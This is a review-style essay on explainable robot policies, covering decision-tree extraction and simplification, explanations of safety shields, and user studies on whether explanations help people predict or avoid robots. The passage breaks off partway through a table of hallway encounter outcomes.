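
Engineers can train a decision tree to imitate a neural network. They run the network, record its action in each situation, and use a learning algorithm to choose the tests that best separate one action from another. VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama published in 2018, is an early method for extracting trees that a machine can verify. If the network still controls the robot, the tree may have low fidelity, like Oh's copy of the pole-balancing network. Replacing the network with the tree avoids this problem, but the robot may then do its job less well.

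When engineers have an explicit MDP, a program can search for a good tree directly instead of copying a network, which is called exact synthesis. dtPaynt uses a logic solver to look for the shallowest tree that can represent a good policy. But no known method for finding the smallest possible tree stays fast as problems grow. In *dtControl 2+ε*, Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) compared several tools on 38 test problems, with a limit of 20 minutes each, and dtPaynt solved only 15.

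### What a machine can prove and what a person can notice

Once a policy fixes the action in every state, what happens next depends only on chance. A program called a model checker can then calculate the probability that the robot ever reaches a bad state. If the number of states is finite, the checker works through the same states whether the policy is a tree or a table, so it can prove that a policy is safe even if nobody can read it.

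A small decision tree makes it easier to prove a policy safe when the policy depends on continuous measurements, such as joint angles. The verifier can't check infinitely many situations one by one, so it has to reason about whole regions of them. Every situation that ends at the same leaf gets the same action, so a tree with three leaves has three regions to examine. A neural network has no ready-made regions, because thousands of weights may contribute to each decision.

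Proof and reading catch different mistakes. Suppose an engineer enters an arm's stopping distance as 0.2 m when it is really 0.5 m. The checker may prove that the arm never hits anybody, but the proof holds only for an arm that stops in 0.2 m. An engineer who reads in the tree that the arm brakes when a person is 0.25 m away may recognise that this is too late. But a reader can easily overlook a chain of five unlikely events that ends in a collision, while the checker includes every such chain in its calculation.

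### Giving up a little performance for a much smaller tree

Kinská and colleagues built their tool, dtControl 2+ε, to find a small tree T that satisfies

|V_T(s₀) − V*(s₀)| ≤ ε

V_T(s₀) is the value of following the tree from the starting state s₀, V*(s₀) is the best possible value, and the engineer chooses the permitted loss ε. The tool first computes an optimal policy and drops the states that the robot never reaches or where the choice of action makes no difference. It then learns a tree from the remaining states. To shrink this tree further, it looks for places where a single action could replace a test and its two leaves, and makes the replacement that loses the least value. It repeats this until any further replacement would exceed the permitted loss ε.

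In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles. Whichever way it tries to move, it has a 10% chance of sliding south instead. An exact tree from the older tool, dtControl 2, has 33 nodes. Dropping irrelevant states reduces it to 21 nodes with no loss, and allowing a loss of 0.001 reduces it to five. Under the five-node tree, the robot goes up to the top edge, right to the corner and down. This rule is easy to remember but slightly riskier than the best policy, because the robot may slide into an obstacle on its way up.

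Kinská and colleagues ran 12 versions of their method on each of the 38 problems and took the smallest tree for each problem. They counted a tree as explainable if it had at most 15 nodes.

| Permitted loss ε | Problems with a tree of at most 15 nodes (out of 38) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15 |
| 0.000001 | 28 |
| 0.01 | 30 |

Nearly all of the reduction in tree size comes from allowing the first millionth of loss. With a loss of 0.01, 18 of the problems need only a single-node tree, where the system takes one action whenever it is available and otherwise chooses at random. In one case, a protocol for computer processes that share a resource, the older tool's tree had 171,373 nodes and the new one has a single node, because every possible choice led to the goal. An engineer would have struggled to discover this by reading the older tree.

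The 15-node standard is based only on size, but Kinská and colleagues note that the complexity of the tests also matters. Five tests that each combine six measurements may be harder to follow than 20 that each compare one distance with a number.

A small loss can also matter a lot for safety. The limit applies only to the value from the starting state, so the tool can remove the part of the policy that handles a rare situation. Suppose the value is the probability of finishing a trip without an accident, the permitted loss is 0.001, and a person steps into the robot's path on one trip in 2,000. Even if the robot then always hit them, the loss would be only 0.0005, so the tool could delete the test for a person and stay within the limit.

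Something similar happened in a model of two stations that share a communication line. The older tool's tree had 125 nodes. With a loss of 0.000001 the new tree had five, and with 0.01 it had three. The reduction from five nodes to three removed the branch for handling collisions between messages. That only delays a computer network slightly, but an engineer who simplified a robot's policy this way would need to protect the rare dangerous cases separately, for example with a shield.

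### Explaining what a shield blocks

A shield is usually a large table of permitted actions, so it can be as hard to read as the policy it constrains. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) keep the shield and add decision trees that explain it.

Their method starts from an MDP and a safety rule, such as never hitting an obstacle. The risk of a state, risk(s, h), is the probability of breaking the rule within the next h steps if the robot behaves as safely as it can. The risk of an action a is the average risk of the states it may lead to:

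risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · risk(s′, h − 1)

Suppose a mobile robot is approaching a blind corner where, even with the safest driving, it would have a 60% chance of hitting somebody. (The numbers are invented.)

| Action | Chance of ending up at the corner | Risk of the action |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 10% | 6% |
| Slow down | 2% | 1.2% |
| Stop | 0% | 0% |

The designer sets the highest risk that an action may have, and this limit sorts all states into four classes:

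- safe, where every action is within the limit
- critical, where some actions are within it and others are not
- dangerous, where every action exceeds it, although the robot has not yet broken the rule
- unsafe, where the robot has already broken the rule

The robot's current state is critical if the limit is 5%, and the shield blocks only the first action. With a limit of 10%, that state is safe and the robot may keep going. In a dangerous state, the shield permits only the action with the lowest risk.

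The limit applies to each action separately. The calculation assumes that the robot will act as safely as possible afterwards, but the shield allows it to take another risk at the next step. A robot that takes 20 actions, each with an independent 5% chance of an accident, has a 64% chance of at least one accident. An engineer who sees "safe" in a tree therefore also needs to know the limit and how often the robot may take that much risk.

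Rieder and colleagues illustrate the three levels of explanation with a vehicle at position 3 and an obstacle at position 7, where an operator asks why the vehicle may not keep its speed. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. The second tree shows that braking is the only permitted action when the distance is below 5 metres, though keeping the same speed would also be allowed at a greater distance. The third level shows that keeping its speed would move the vehicle to position 5, and from there even braking would bring it to the obstacle within two more steps.

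When the results of actions are uncertain, the third level collects the most likely sequences that end in an accident until their combined probability exceeds the limit. In a simulated grid of slippery ice with holes, the limit was 7.5%. Moving north from one square was forbidden, and the explanation listed sequences with a total probability of 8%.

Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by the number of nodes in the trees. The table gives their results for a simulated self-driving car on a motorway and for an aircraft that must stay near the centre line as it taxis.

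| Test | Rows in the shield's table | Nodes in one tree for the whole shield | Nodes in first-level tree | Average nodes in second-level trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
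| Taxiing, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

All the trees are far smaller than the tables. Splitting the explanation into levels helps most in the hardest test, where a first-level and a second-level tree together have about 102 nodes, compared with 555 for the single tree. But in three of the six tests, the two levels together have more nodes than the single tree. Only two of the first-level trees meet Kinská and colleagues' 15-node standard. That standard may be too strict here, because a person who asks about one situation needs to follow only one path through each tree.

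The safety guarantee comes from the shield, which would block the same actions if nobody ever looked at a tree. The trees copy the shield exactly, but they don't explain the policy underneath. In a safe state the shield allows every action, so the trees can't show an engineer or a co-worker which one the robot will choose. The trees are most likely to help by letting an engineer notice a mistake in the model. If the first tree put the boundary between critical and safe at 10 metres, an engineer who knew that a fully loaded vehicle needs 12 metres to stop could correct it. Rieder and colleagues leave it to future work to study whether people understand the trees.

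### Checking a planner that stores no policy

Some robots never have a complete policy that engineers could turn into a tree. A robot that can't fully observe its situation keeps a belief, which is a list of possible situations with a probability for each. POMCP, a widely used planner, simulates many possible futures from the current belief, picks an action and repeats the process at the next step. It works out actions only for the beliefs the robot reaches.

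Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2020), in *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, check a robot's recorded decisions against an expert's expectations. Their example is a mobile robot on a path with eight segments, each of which may be clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. The robot can't directly observe how obstructed a segment is and has to choose a slow, medium or fast speed. An expert writes a rule with an unknown threshold, for example that the robot should go fast if the probability that a segment is clear is at least x, and may require x to be at least 0.9. A solver then finds the value of x that makes the rule agree with as many recorded decisions as possible.

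Suppose the record contains five decisions (a simplified case with invented numbers):

| Probability that the segment is clear | Speed chosen |
|---|---|
| 0.97 | Fast |
| 0.95 | Fast |
| 0.93 | Fast |
| 0.91 | Medium |
| 0.55 | Fast |

With x at 0.93, the rule fits four decisions and flags the fifth, in which the robot went fast although the segment was quite likely to be obstructed. Without the expert's minimum of 0.9, the solver could have set x at 0.55. The rule would still fit four decisions, but it would flag the cautious choice at 0.91 instead of the reckless one.

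To test the method, Mazzi and colleagues gave the planner a wrong setting that caused some bad decisions. The method detected these decisions better than standard techniques for finding anomalies. It improved the area under the curve, a common measure of how well a detector separates faulty cases from sound ones, by up to 47%.

In a second paper, *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2021) turned such rules into a shield that blocks unexpected actions before the robot takes them. They again gave the planner a wrong setting, which caused occasional bad decisions but barely changed its average performance. An engineer who looked only at average scores would probably have missed it. The planner performed better with the shield than without it, even when some of the recorded decisions used to fit the rule were wrong.

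Here an expert's understanding does change the robot's behaviour, because the rule the expert can read is also the rule that blocks the action. But Mazzi and colleagues treat unexpected decisions as unsafe, and there can be a good reason for a surprising choice. The rule for going fast depends only on the current segment, whereas the planner takes account of the whole path. If the planner slowed the robot because of something further ahead, a shield that required high speed on a clear segment would override a sensible decision. The tests measured task performance on two problems the researchers knew well, and a wrong expectation would be harder to spot in an unfamiliar problem.

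### A readable summary that hides the danger

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Risk Mitigation in Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios*, a master's thesis by Iucci (2021), shows how a readable policy can both help and mislead an engineer. In the thesis, a simulated warehouse robot drives among shelves, boxes and people. To reduce risk, a neural network multiplies the navigation software's proposed speed by a factor between 0 and 1.4.

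Iucci split the reward into five parts, for distance from obstacles, suitable speed, progress towards the goal, collisions and direction of turning, which made it possible to compare the actions in a particular situation. In one scene the robot was turning quickly towards an obstacle and chose a factor of 0.9, although 0.4 would have earned the most reward. Iucci also used Hayes and Shah's method to describe the policy in words. An engineer who read the description of a policy trained for only 1,000 rounds would know that the robot was not ready, because it showed that a fast robot would speed up when the nearest obstacle was in the critical zone, within about 30 cm.

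According to the description after longer training, the robot would stop if an obstacle was in the critical zone, but its recorded decisions there were much less reassuring.

| Robot's speed | Stopped | Slowed down | Kept its speed | Sped up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38% | 25% | 18% | 19% |
| Medium | 57% | 18% | 14% | 11% |
| Fast | 47% | 23% | 15% | 15% |

When the robot was moving fast with an obstacle less than 30 cm away, it failed to slow down in about 30% of its decisions. The description leaves this out because it reports only the most frequent action in each state, a restriction Iucci acknowledges. Some of the variation may come from earlier in training, because Iucci collected the data while the robot was still learning. The data exclude the random actions it took to explore.

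The description also mentions only the robot's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle, so an engineer can't tell from it whether the robot treats a person differently from a shelf. Iucci used the explanations to improve the reward over several rounds, and the robot's choices became more varied and mostly matched what Iucci expected. The thesis doesn't compare the number of collisions before and after these changes.

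### Do repairs based on explanations reduce accidents?

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim for readable policies, calling safety "a product of explainability". Its system summarises a policy as a graph. Each node stands for a group of similar situations, and each arrow for an action that leads from one group to another. The system adds learned estimates of the future reward and the risk of breaking a safety rule to the graph.

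They tested it with a simulated agent that had to reach a goal without hitting walls or obstacles. They used the graph to find the riskiest situations and deliberately disturbed the agent's choices there. Disturbing half of those choices cut the agent's safety score, the share of the maximum running time during which it behaved safely, by about 72%. They then tried three repairs from earlier research. Two replace a risky action with one from a separate safety policy, and the third trains the agent to balance the task against safety. Under the same disturbance, the unrepaired agent was affected most. The best repaired agent was hardly affected, though the paper shows this only as curves on a plot.

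The repairs reduced violations, but the explanations were probably not the reason. The researchers chose the repairs, and the safety policies came from existing methods. A program could replace the action whenever the risk estimate exceeded a limit, without anyone looking at the graph. The test may also have favoured the repairs, because a risk estimate determined both where the researchers disturbed the agent and where the first two repairs intervened. If the estimate wrongly rated a situation as harmless, the test would not have revealed the error.

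The estimates were not very accurate either. The paper's introduction gives the error in the risk estimates as below 33.5%, but in the results only one of the five agents tested meets that figure. The errors for the other four ranged from 43% to 63%. The graphs predicted the agent's actual action between 32% and 63% of the time.

Shefin and colleagues also recruited 270 people, some students and others from an online panel, and divided them into nine groups of 30. Each group received one of three kinds of explanation for an agent with one of the three repairs. The participants watched videos in which the agent succeeded normally, failed when disturbed and succeeded after the repair. They then answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky situation, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They also chose which of two agents was safer. The last column of the table averages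 the published results for the three repairs.

| Explanation | Correct answers, unrepaired agent | Correct answers, repaired agents | Chose the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and risk estimates for single moments | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70.0% |
| Graph of the whole policy | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84.4% |
| Graph with the estimates | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81.1% |

Adding the estimates to the graph made no difference for the unrepaired agent, where a misunderstanding would matter most. For the repaired agents, it raised the score by 3.7 percentage points, or about ten answers out of 270. The graph's score of 40.2% for one repaired agent doesn't fit its average of 73.7%, so one of the published figures seems to be wrong. Every group received some explanation, so the study can't show whether people would have done as well from the videos alone. The participants judged the agents but did not repair them.

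In *Interactive Explanations*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) did let people make the repairs, though in a clone of the video game *Super Mario Bros.* rather than on a robot. Thirteen people with no expertise in reinforcement learning could pause the game, ask why the computer-controlled Mario had or hadn't taken an action, and edit the explanation to correct his behaviour. If Mario ran into an enemy, for example, a user could enter a jump as the right action and killing the enemy as the goal. The system then trained on that situation for a few seconds and updated the policy.

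Twelve of the 13 participants got Mario through a level with three built-in faults, and fixing all three took them about 25 minutes on average. Eight made every change they wanted. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also tried to remove the faults by changing the reward and training eight new agents from scratch, which took three to seven hours each. Six agents overcame two of the three faults, and the other two overcame none. The comparison supports repairing a policy this way, but it doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because no group used the same editing tools without them.

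## Do explanations help people predict what a robot will do?

A co-worker who relies on foresight to keep clear of a robot has to know what it will do next. Researchers test whether explanations help by showing people a robot and asking them to predict its next action or work out why it failed. Most also ask how clear or useful the explanation was. People's ratings of an explanation often don't match how well they can use it.

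### The same rules as text, a tree or a program

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, recruited 231 people online and gave each one explanation of how a simulated car drives on a three-lane motorway. The explanation was a decision tree three levels deep, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented version of that text, or a short program. All four contained the rules the car followed, so they differed only in format.

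Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car. They then saw four eight-second clips and predicted the car's next moves in each, choosing from five options. For one clip, the options might include moving right and speeding up, or keeping the same speed and crashing into the car ahead. Participants then repeated the four predictions with the explanation. After adjusting for their results without an explanation, people got about 1.3 more of the four answers right with the tree than with the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than with the ordinary text.

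Tambwekar and Gombolay also calculated a score that takes confidence into account:

score = Σ c_after · δ_after − Σ c_before · δ_before

For each prediction, δ is 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, and c is the person's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. The score can range from −8 to 8. People scored 2.5 points higher with the tree than with the simplified text, and 1.4 points higher with the program than with the simplified text.

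A score can rise because people become more confident, even if their predictions don't improve. Someone who gets two of the four answers right with a confidence of 0.6, and then three right with a confidence of 0.8, scores (2.4 − 0.8) − (1.2 − 1.2) = 1.6. Someone who gets all four right both times, and whose confidence rises from 0.6 to 1, also scores 1.6. The number of correct answers is therefore the clearer evidence that people predicted the car better with the tree.

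In the questionnaire, people rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than either the tree or the program, although they had predicted the car's behavior less accurately with it. They found the tree and both texts easier to use than the program. Each participant saw only one format, so these are comparisons between groups, and nobody chose text over a tree.

The more computing experience people had, the better they did with the tree and the program relative to the simplified text. But only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computing experience, so they can't account for the tree's whole advantage. If those 46 were spread evenly across the groups and each got four more answers right with the tree, while nobody else improved, the tree's average lead would be only about 0.8 answers.

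The introductory video had two versions, both made with the same policy. In one, the car reached a finish line, and in the other, it crashed. People who saw the crash had a worse attitude towards the car, but their prediction scores were not significantly different. The detailed results don't support the idea that the crash also affected how useful the explanation was, though the abstract could give that impression.

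No group repeated the predictions without an explanation. Some of the improvement between the two rounds could have come from seeing the clips again, so the study shows that the tree worked better than the text but not how much either helped.

### Working out why a robot stopped

A person can also use an explanation to diagnose a failure. LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, showed 186 people videos of a mobile robot that had to pick up a screw and place it in a tray. An experimenter made the robot fail by leaving the screw bin empty, moving the bin, or putting the tray out of reach. The robot then gave one of three messages:

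- that it could not complete its task
- which step had failed, for example that it could not pick up a screw because it was not able to detect one
- the cause of the problem, which the robot gave before it attempted the step that would have failed

Each person watched three videos, with a different failure and a different kind of message in each. They then chose the cause of the failure from a list. The table shows how many chose correctly.

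| What went wrong | Robot reported only that it had failed | Robot named the failed step | Robot gave the cause in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin was empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Bin had moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Tray was out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

Naming the failed step helped much less than giving the cause, and it led some people to the wrong answer. When the bin was empty, 52% of those told which step had failed decided that the robot could not detect screws that were in the bin, compared with 5% of those told only that the robot had failed. The message was accurate, because the robot had failed to detect a screw, but a worker who drew the wrong conclusion might check the camera instead of refilling the bin.

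People also rated how much each message helped them understand the failure, on a scale from 1 to 7. Averaged over the three failures, the bare report of failure scored 2.4, the message naming the failed step 4.9 and the message giving the cause 5.9. Of the 186 people, 127 chose the message that helped them most as their favourite. Naming the failed step doubled the rating of the bare report, but it increased correct answers by much less, and not at all when the bin had moved.

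People's confidence was an even poorer guide to whether their diagnosis was right. Those who heard only that the robot had failed rated their confidence at 5.2 out of 7, although most of them were wrong about two of the three failures. Confidence was only 0.8 points higher, at 6.0, among people who were also told the cause.

The best message came earlier than the others and contained more information, so the experiment can't show how much the timing contributed. Since the robot had given the cause, the question mostly tested whether people had heard and understood it. People did not have to predict what the robot would do next or decide how to approach it.

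### Showing which objects affect the robot

Another kind of explanation highlights the things that influence a robot's decisions. De Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Immersive Explainability*, put 24 people in virtual reality beside a robot that used a neural network to steer around furniture. In some scenes, each object had a white outline, which was thicker if the object had more influence on the robot's speed. Other scenes showed the beams of the robot's distance sensor, both displays, or neither. After the robot had moved for three seconds and stopped, people ranked five objects by their importance to the robot.

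The researchers compared each ranking with the correct one using Kendall's τ. Five objects form ten pairs. If a person puts C pairs in the right order and D in the wrong order, then

τ = (C − D) / 10

The average τ was 0.42 without the outlines and 0.52 with them. Ignoring ties, these averages correspond to about 7.1 and 7.6 correct pairs out of ten, an improvement of only about half a pair. The effect size is still large by the usual conventions (partial eta squared = 0.40) because the improvement was consistent across people.

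People could already rank the objects fairly well by looking for ones close to the robot or in its way. The numbers that set the thickness of the outlines also determined the correct ranking, so the task mainly tested whether people could read the outlines. Those numbers covered only the robot's forward speed, so someone who ranked every object correctly might still not know whether the robot would turn left or right, which is what a person standing nearby needs to know.

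The researchers asked people how well they could perceive, understand and predict what the robot was doing, and combined the answers into one score out of 7. They did not test whether people could predict the robot's next movement. The score was 4.6 with no display, 5.5 with either the sensor beams or the outlines, and 5.6 with both. The beams therefore made people feel as well informed as the outlines did, although the beams had no significant effect on the rankings. They may have helped in a way that the ranking task could not detect, for example by showing which objects the robot had noticed.

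People may also be unsure of a robot's goal even when they know what influences its actions. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) describes a test in which 100 people tried to identify which of four goals a game-playing program was pursuing. With two of the explanations, which focused on the program's next action, people identified the goal in 28.7% and 22.5% of cases. They would have been right about 25% of the time by guessing.

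### Judging a robot's plan

In model reconciliation, the robot corrects the person's mistaken beliefs about its task. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a mock search-and-rescue operation. Twenty-seven people each played a commander outside a damaged building, using a map that did not show where the damage had blocked or opened paths. For each of 12 maps, they saw the robot's planned route and judged whether it was the best one or only a workable one.

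A right answer earned 50 points and a wrong one lost 20. For 5 points, a player could buy an explanation that corrected the map. If p is the chance of answering correctly, the expected score is

50p − 20(1 − p) = 70p − 20

So for a player who intended to answer, an explanation was worth buying if it raised p by more than 5/70, or about 7 percentage points. Players could also pass without penalty, and they earned more money for higher scores.

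Chakraborti and colleagues report that people who bought an explanation overwhelmingly chose the right answer. But when an explanation was complete, the right answer was always that the route was the best one, so somebody who ignored the explanation and trusted the robot would also have been right every time. The partial explanations are a better test, because on some maps they only showed that the route was workable. People were mostly right there too, so they probably used the information. The size of the benefit is unknown, because the paper gives these results only in a plot and no group judged the routes without access to explanations.

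Players also bought explanations for about a third of the routes that were already the best on their own map. They may not have recognized that these routes were the best, or they may have been cautious because the researchers had warned them of a 400-point penalty for approving an impossible route. The one-third figure is rough because the paper's totals add up to 447 routes, but 27 people with 12 maps each would have seen 324.

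### Learning a policy and remembering it the next day

Workers who learn about a robot in training have to remember the lesson later, and Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, tested whether two classroom methods would help. Thirty-nine people learned how two simulated robots move around a grid, first from examples and then through exercises. One group drew the path they thought the robot would take. Another drew the path and explained their reasoning. The third saw a wrong path, based on mistakes people had made in an earlier study, and explained and corrected it.

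All three groups then drew paths for new grids, right after the lesson and again 24 to 36 hours later. Narayan counted the correct paths and measured regret, which is how much less reward a person's path earns than the robot's best path. If the best path loses 6 points, a path that loses 7 has a regret of 1 and a path that loses 15 has a regret of 9. Both answers are wrong, but the first suggests a better understanding of the robot.

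Neither teaching method had a significant effect on correct paths or regret in either test. The groups that wrote explanations got slightly more paths right in the second test than in the first, while the other group got slightly fewer. Narayan suggests that the exercises helped people remember the policy. But the difference was far from significant (p = 0.59 for correct paths), and only 30 people took the second test, with as few as eight in a group. Narayan estimates that a conclusive study would need 20 to 40 people per group.

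The robot's policy had a clearer effect on people's predictions than the teaching method did. In the first test, people predicted a robot taxi much more accurately than a robot that could ride a skateboard, where the penalties and rewards of different routes were more closely balanced. Giving a robot a simpler policy may therefore help people predict it more than improving the lessons would.

### When people only rate the robot

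Asking people how well they understand a robot is quicker than testing them. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) presents a standard questionnaire that measures perceived transparency. Such ratings can be hard to interpret without a test. In *Using Theory of Mind in Explanations for Fostering Transparency*, a study with 143 participants, people gave a robot higher transparency ratings when it explained itself. But the ratings were lower when the explanations took account of what people already knew.

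The lower ratings could have at least two causes. The robot may have left out something people needed, in which case a designer should put it back. Or it may have left out only what they already knew, and the explanation seemed thin even though they understood the robot just as well. Ratings can't separate these possibilities, but a prediction test could help.

Some "transparency" scores do include a test. In *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in HRI*, Nair, Rossi and Rossi asked people to watch clips of a robot handling laundry and put them in the right order. This task was worth up to six points, and a short questionnaire was worth up to two. The average score out of eight was 6.6 without explanations, 7.2 with short ones and 5.8 with detailed ones. None of the differences was significant, and only 58 people remained after the researchers removed those who failed the control questions.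 Ordering past events also requires less foresight than predicting the next one.

Ratings can still be informative, but ratings of predictability are a better substitute for a test than ratings of trust. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) found that people who felt better able to predict a system did predict it better, while people who trusted it more predicted it worse.

How much accuracy is lost by giving people the version they prefer also varies. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) tested a simulated robot that helps its user steer and can exaggerate its movements to show which goal it has inferred. Twenty people identified that goal in 54% of trials with ordinary movements, 96% with moderate exaggeration and 99% with strong exaggeration. Some found the strong exaggeration too assertive and preferred the moderate version, which would reduce accuracy by only three percentage points.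 In Tambwekar and Gombolay's study, by contrast, people given simplified text instead of a tree scored more than 25 percentage points lower.

### What a high score can hide

Even a very good score on a prediction test may be a poor measure of a person's safety. Suppose a robot arm can be in 100 situations and could hit someone in five of them. Anna correctly predicts what the arm will do in the other 95, but in those five she expects it to wait when it is about to move towards her. Ben makes 20 mistakes, all in situations where contact is impossible. The table uses the earlier example, in which an arm makes 200 unusual moves into people's paths each year and its protective stop fails once in 1,000 conflicts.

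| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the 95 harmless situations | 95 | 75 |
| Correct answers in the five dangerous situations | 0 | 5 |
| Score on the whole test | 95% | 80% |
| Dangerous moves anticipated per year | 0 | 200 |
| Expected contacts per year with the stop | 0.2 | 0 |
| Expected contacts per year without the stop | 200 | 0 |

These numbers are invented and are based on the assumption that a person who anticipates a move always gets out of the way. Anna has the higher score but Ben is safer, so a study that reported only their averages would wrongly rank Anna as the safer of the two.

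A short test might not reveal Anna's mistakes. If researchers picked four of the 100 situations at random, they would have an 81% chance of missing all five dangerous ones and giving Anna full marks. Even with 20 questions, the chance would be 32%. Researchers therefore need to include the dangerous situations deliberately and report those results separately.

They should also record which way people were wrong. If Ben expects the arm to move when it will actually wait, he may step back unnecessarily and lose a few seconds. Anna's mistake could get her hit. Narayan's regret measure distinguishes small errors from large ones, but it measures error by the reward the robot would lose, which could be the same for both mistakes.

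Anna's safety also depends on how confident she is in her predictions. If she knew that she couldn't predict the arm in those five situations, she could keep her distance when one came up, but she would have no reason to if she felt sure that the arm would wait. An explanation that made her more confident without correcting her prediction would therefore increase the danger. To detect this, researchers would have to report confidence separately for wrong answers in dangerous situations, because an average over all answers would hide it.

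People also have an easier task in a test than beside a moving robot. Tambwekar and Gombolay's participants could replay the introductory video as often as they liked. If a worker needs four seconds to follow a decision tree to the right leaf, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels two metres in that time. A test also tells people when to pay attention to the robot, whereas a worker may be looking at a box or talking to a colleague when the arm starts to move. Tambwekar and Gombolay acknowledge that their results may differ with a real car, and that people watching a simulation may not feel that anything is at stake.

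A poor score is easier to interpret than a good one. If people can't predict what the robot will do when they have the explanation in front of them and time to think, they are unlikely to do so while they work. A good score shows only that they could predict it with that time and explanation.

One way to prepare people for rare dangers is to let them choose which situations to study. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) built a system that finds video clips of a program's behaviour that match a user's description. For example, a user can ask to see a simulated car that starts in the first lane behind another car and ends in the fourth lane. In a test with people who knew something about AI, those who used the system were better at finding faulty behaviour than those who saw a fixed selection of clips. A trainer could use a similar system to show workers every recorded case in which a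 robot arm moved towards a person, though the recordings can miss rare situations.

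## Do people who can read a robot's intentions stay out of harm's way?

Someone who can predict what a robot will do in a quiz may still walk into its path, so some researchers instead watch how people behave near a moving robot. One outcome they count is a path conflict, in which a person and a robot get in each other's way and at least one has to stop or swerve. In two hallway experiments, people had fewer conflicts with a robot that signalled where it was going, but one of the signals worked only after people had seen it in use.

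The experiments described here mostly tested signals of intent, which show people what the robot is about to do, rather than explanations of its policy, which describe what it would do in other situations, or why.

### Turn signals in a hallway

Service robots roam the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin, where they and the people they meet often block each other's way. Fernandez, John and colleagues (2018), in *Passive Demonstrations of Light-Based Robot Signals for Improved Human Interpretability*, tested whether turn signals like a car's would help. They built a hallway 17.5 m long and 1.85 m wide, and asked people to walk down it one at a time while a robot came the other way at 0.75 m/s. When the person was 2.75 m away, the robot moved into the lane on its left. It stopped if the person came within 1 m.

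For half of the participants, yellow lights on the robot's left side started blinking when the person was 7 m away. Half of all participants also saw the robot change lanes once, with or without the lights, at the far end of the hallway before they came near it. Fernandez and colleagues call this a passive demonstration because nobody told people to watch. The table shows how many of the ten people in each group had a conflict.

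| | Without lights | With lights |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | 10 | 9 |
| Demonstration at the far end | 7 | 2 |

The lights made almost no difference to people who had not seen them in use. In a pilot study with 13 people, some thought the lights showed which side they should move to. In the main experiment, anyone who thought this would have stepped into the robot's path. One demonstration corrected the mistake for most people. They learned that the robot moves towards the blinking side, and could then use the lights to anticipate the move. *Interaction and Autonomy in RoboCup@Home and Building-Wide Intelligence* (2018), from the same project, also reports that the demonstration cut conflicts with the lit robot from 90% to 20%.

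Someone walking at 1.25 m/s would have had about two seconds between the first blink and the robot's turn, which is enough time to step aside but too little to listen to an explanation of how the robot plans.

The experiment was small, and two conflicts among ten people are compatible with a true conflict rate anywhere between about 3% and 56%. Fernandez and colleagues also left out four people who had stopped in front of the robot to test its abilities or get a response from it. Such people would be among the most likely to block a robot in a real corridor.

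The researchers also designed the hallway to produce conflicts. In the pilot study, people tended to keep to their right, so the robot always moved to its left, into the lane they were likely to choose. A robot that kept to its own right would probably have avoided many of these conflicts without any lights. The result shows that people can use a signal to avoid a robot that behaves awkwardly, but an engineer might do better to fix the behaviour.

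### A robot that looks where it is going

Hart, Mirsky and colleagues (2019), in *Unclogging Our Arteries*, looked for a signal that people would understand without a demonstration. They mounted a screen on a similar robot and displayed a head that turned towards the lane the robot was about to enter. They counted a conflict when the person and the robot came within 1 m of each other as they crossed paths. This happened to eight of the 16 people who met this robot and to all 11 who met a robot with turn signals instead.

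The paper reports a significant difference between the head and the lights (p = 0.004), but then contradicts itself by reporting no significant difference between the same two signals. An exact test on the published counts gives a p-value of about 0.008, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Neither signal gave people much time. The new robot detected people less reliably from a distance, so it signalled at 4 m instead of 7 m, and still changed lanes at 2.75 m. If the robot and the person moved at the speeds assumed above, people had about 0.6 seconds between the start of the signal and the start of the lane change. The head took 1.5 seconds to turn, so it would still have been turning when the robot began changing lanes. With more time, both signals might have worked better.

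Only one of the robots had a face, and a face might make people more attentive wherever it looks. To rule this out, researchers would need a third robot whose face always looked straight ahead.

Hart and colleagues also summarise work on other signals. Shrestha and colleagues had a robot project an arrow onto the floor, and found that the arrow effectively showed people in a hallway which way the robot would go. Lynch and colleagues found that eye contact from simulated walkers in a virtual hallway did not significantly help people work out the walkers' paths. Eye contact suggests somebody has noticed you, but it doesn't show which side they will pass on.

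### Conflicts and actual contact

Before the robot experiment, Hart and colleagues ran a field study that involved only people and did record physical contact. Two of the researchers walked towards strangers in a busy university hallway, sometimes looking where they were going and sometimes looking the opposite way. A third recorded what happened in 116 encounters.

| Outcome | Looked where they were going (43 encounters) | Looked the other way (73 encounters) |
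|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 30 (70%) | 37 (51%) |
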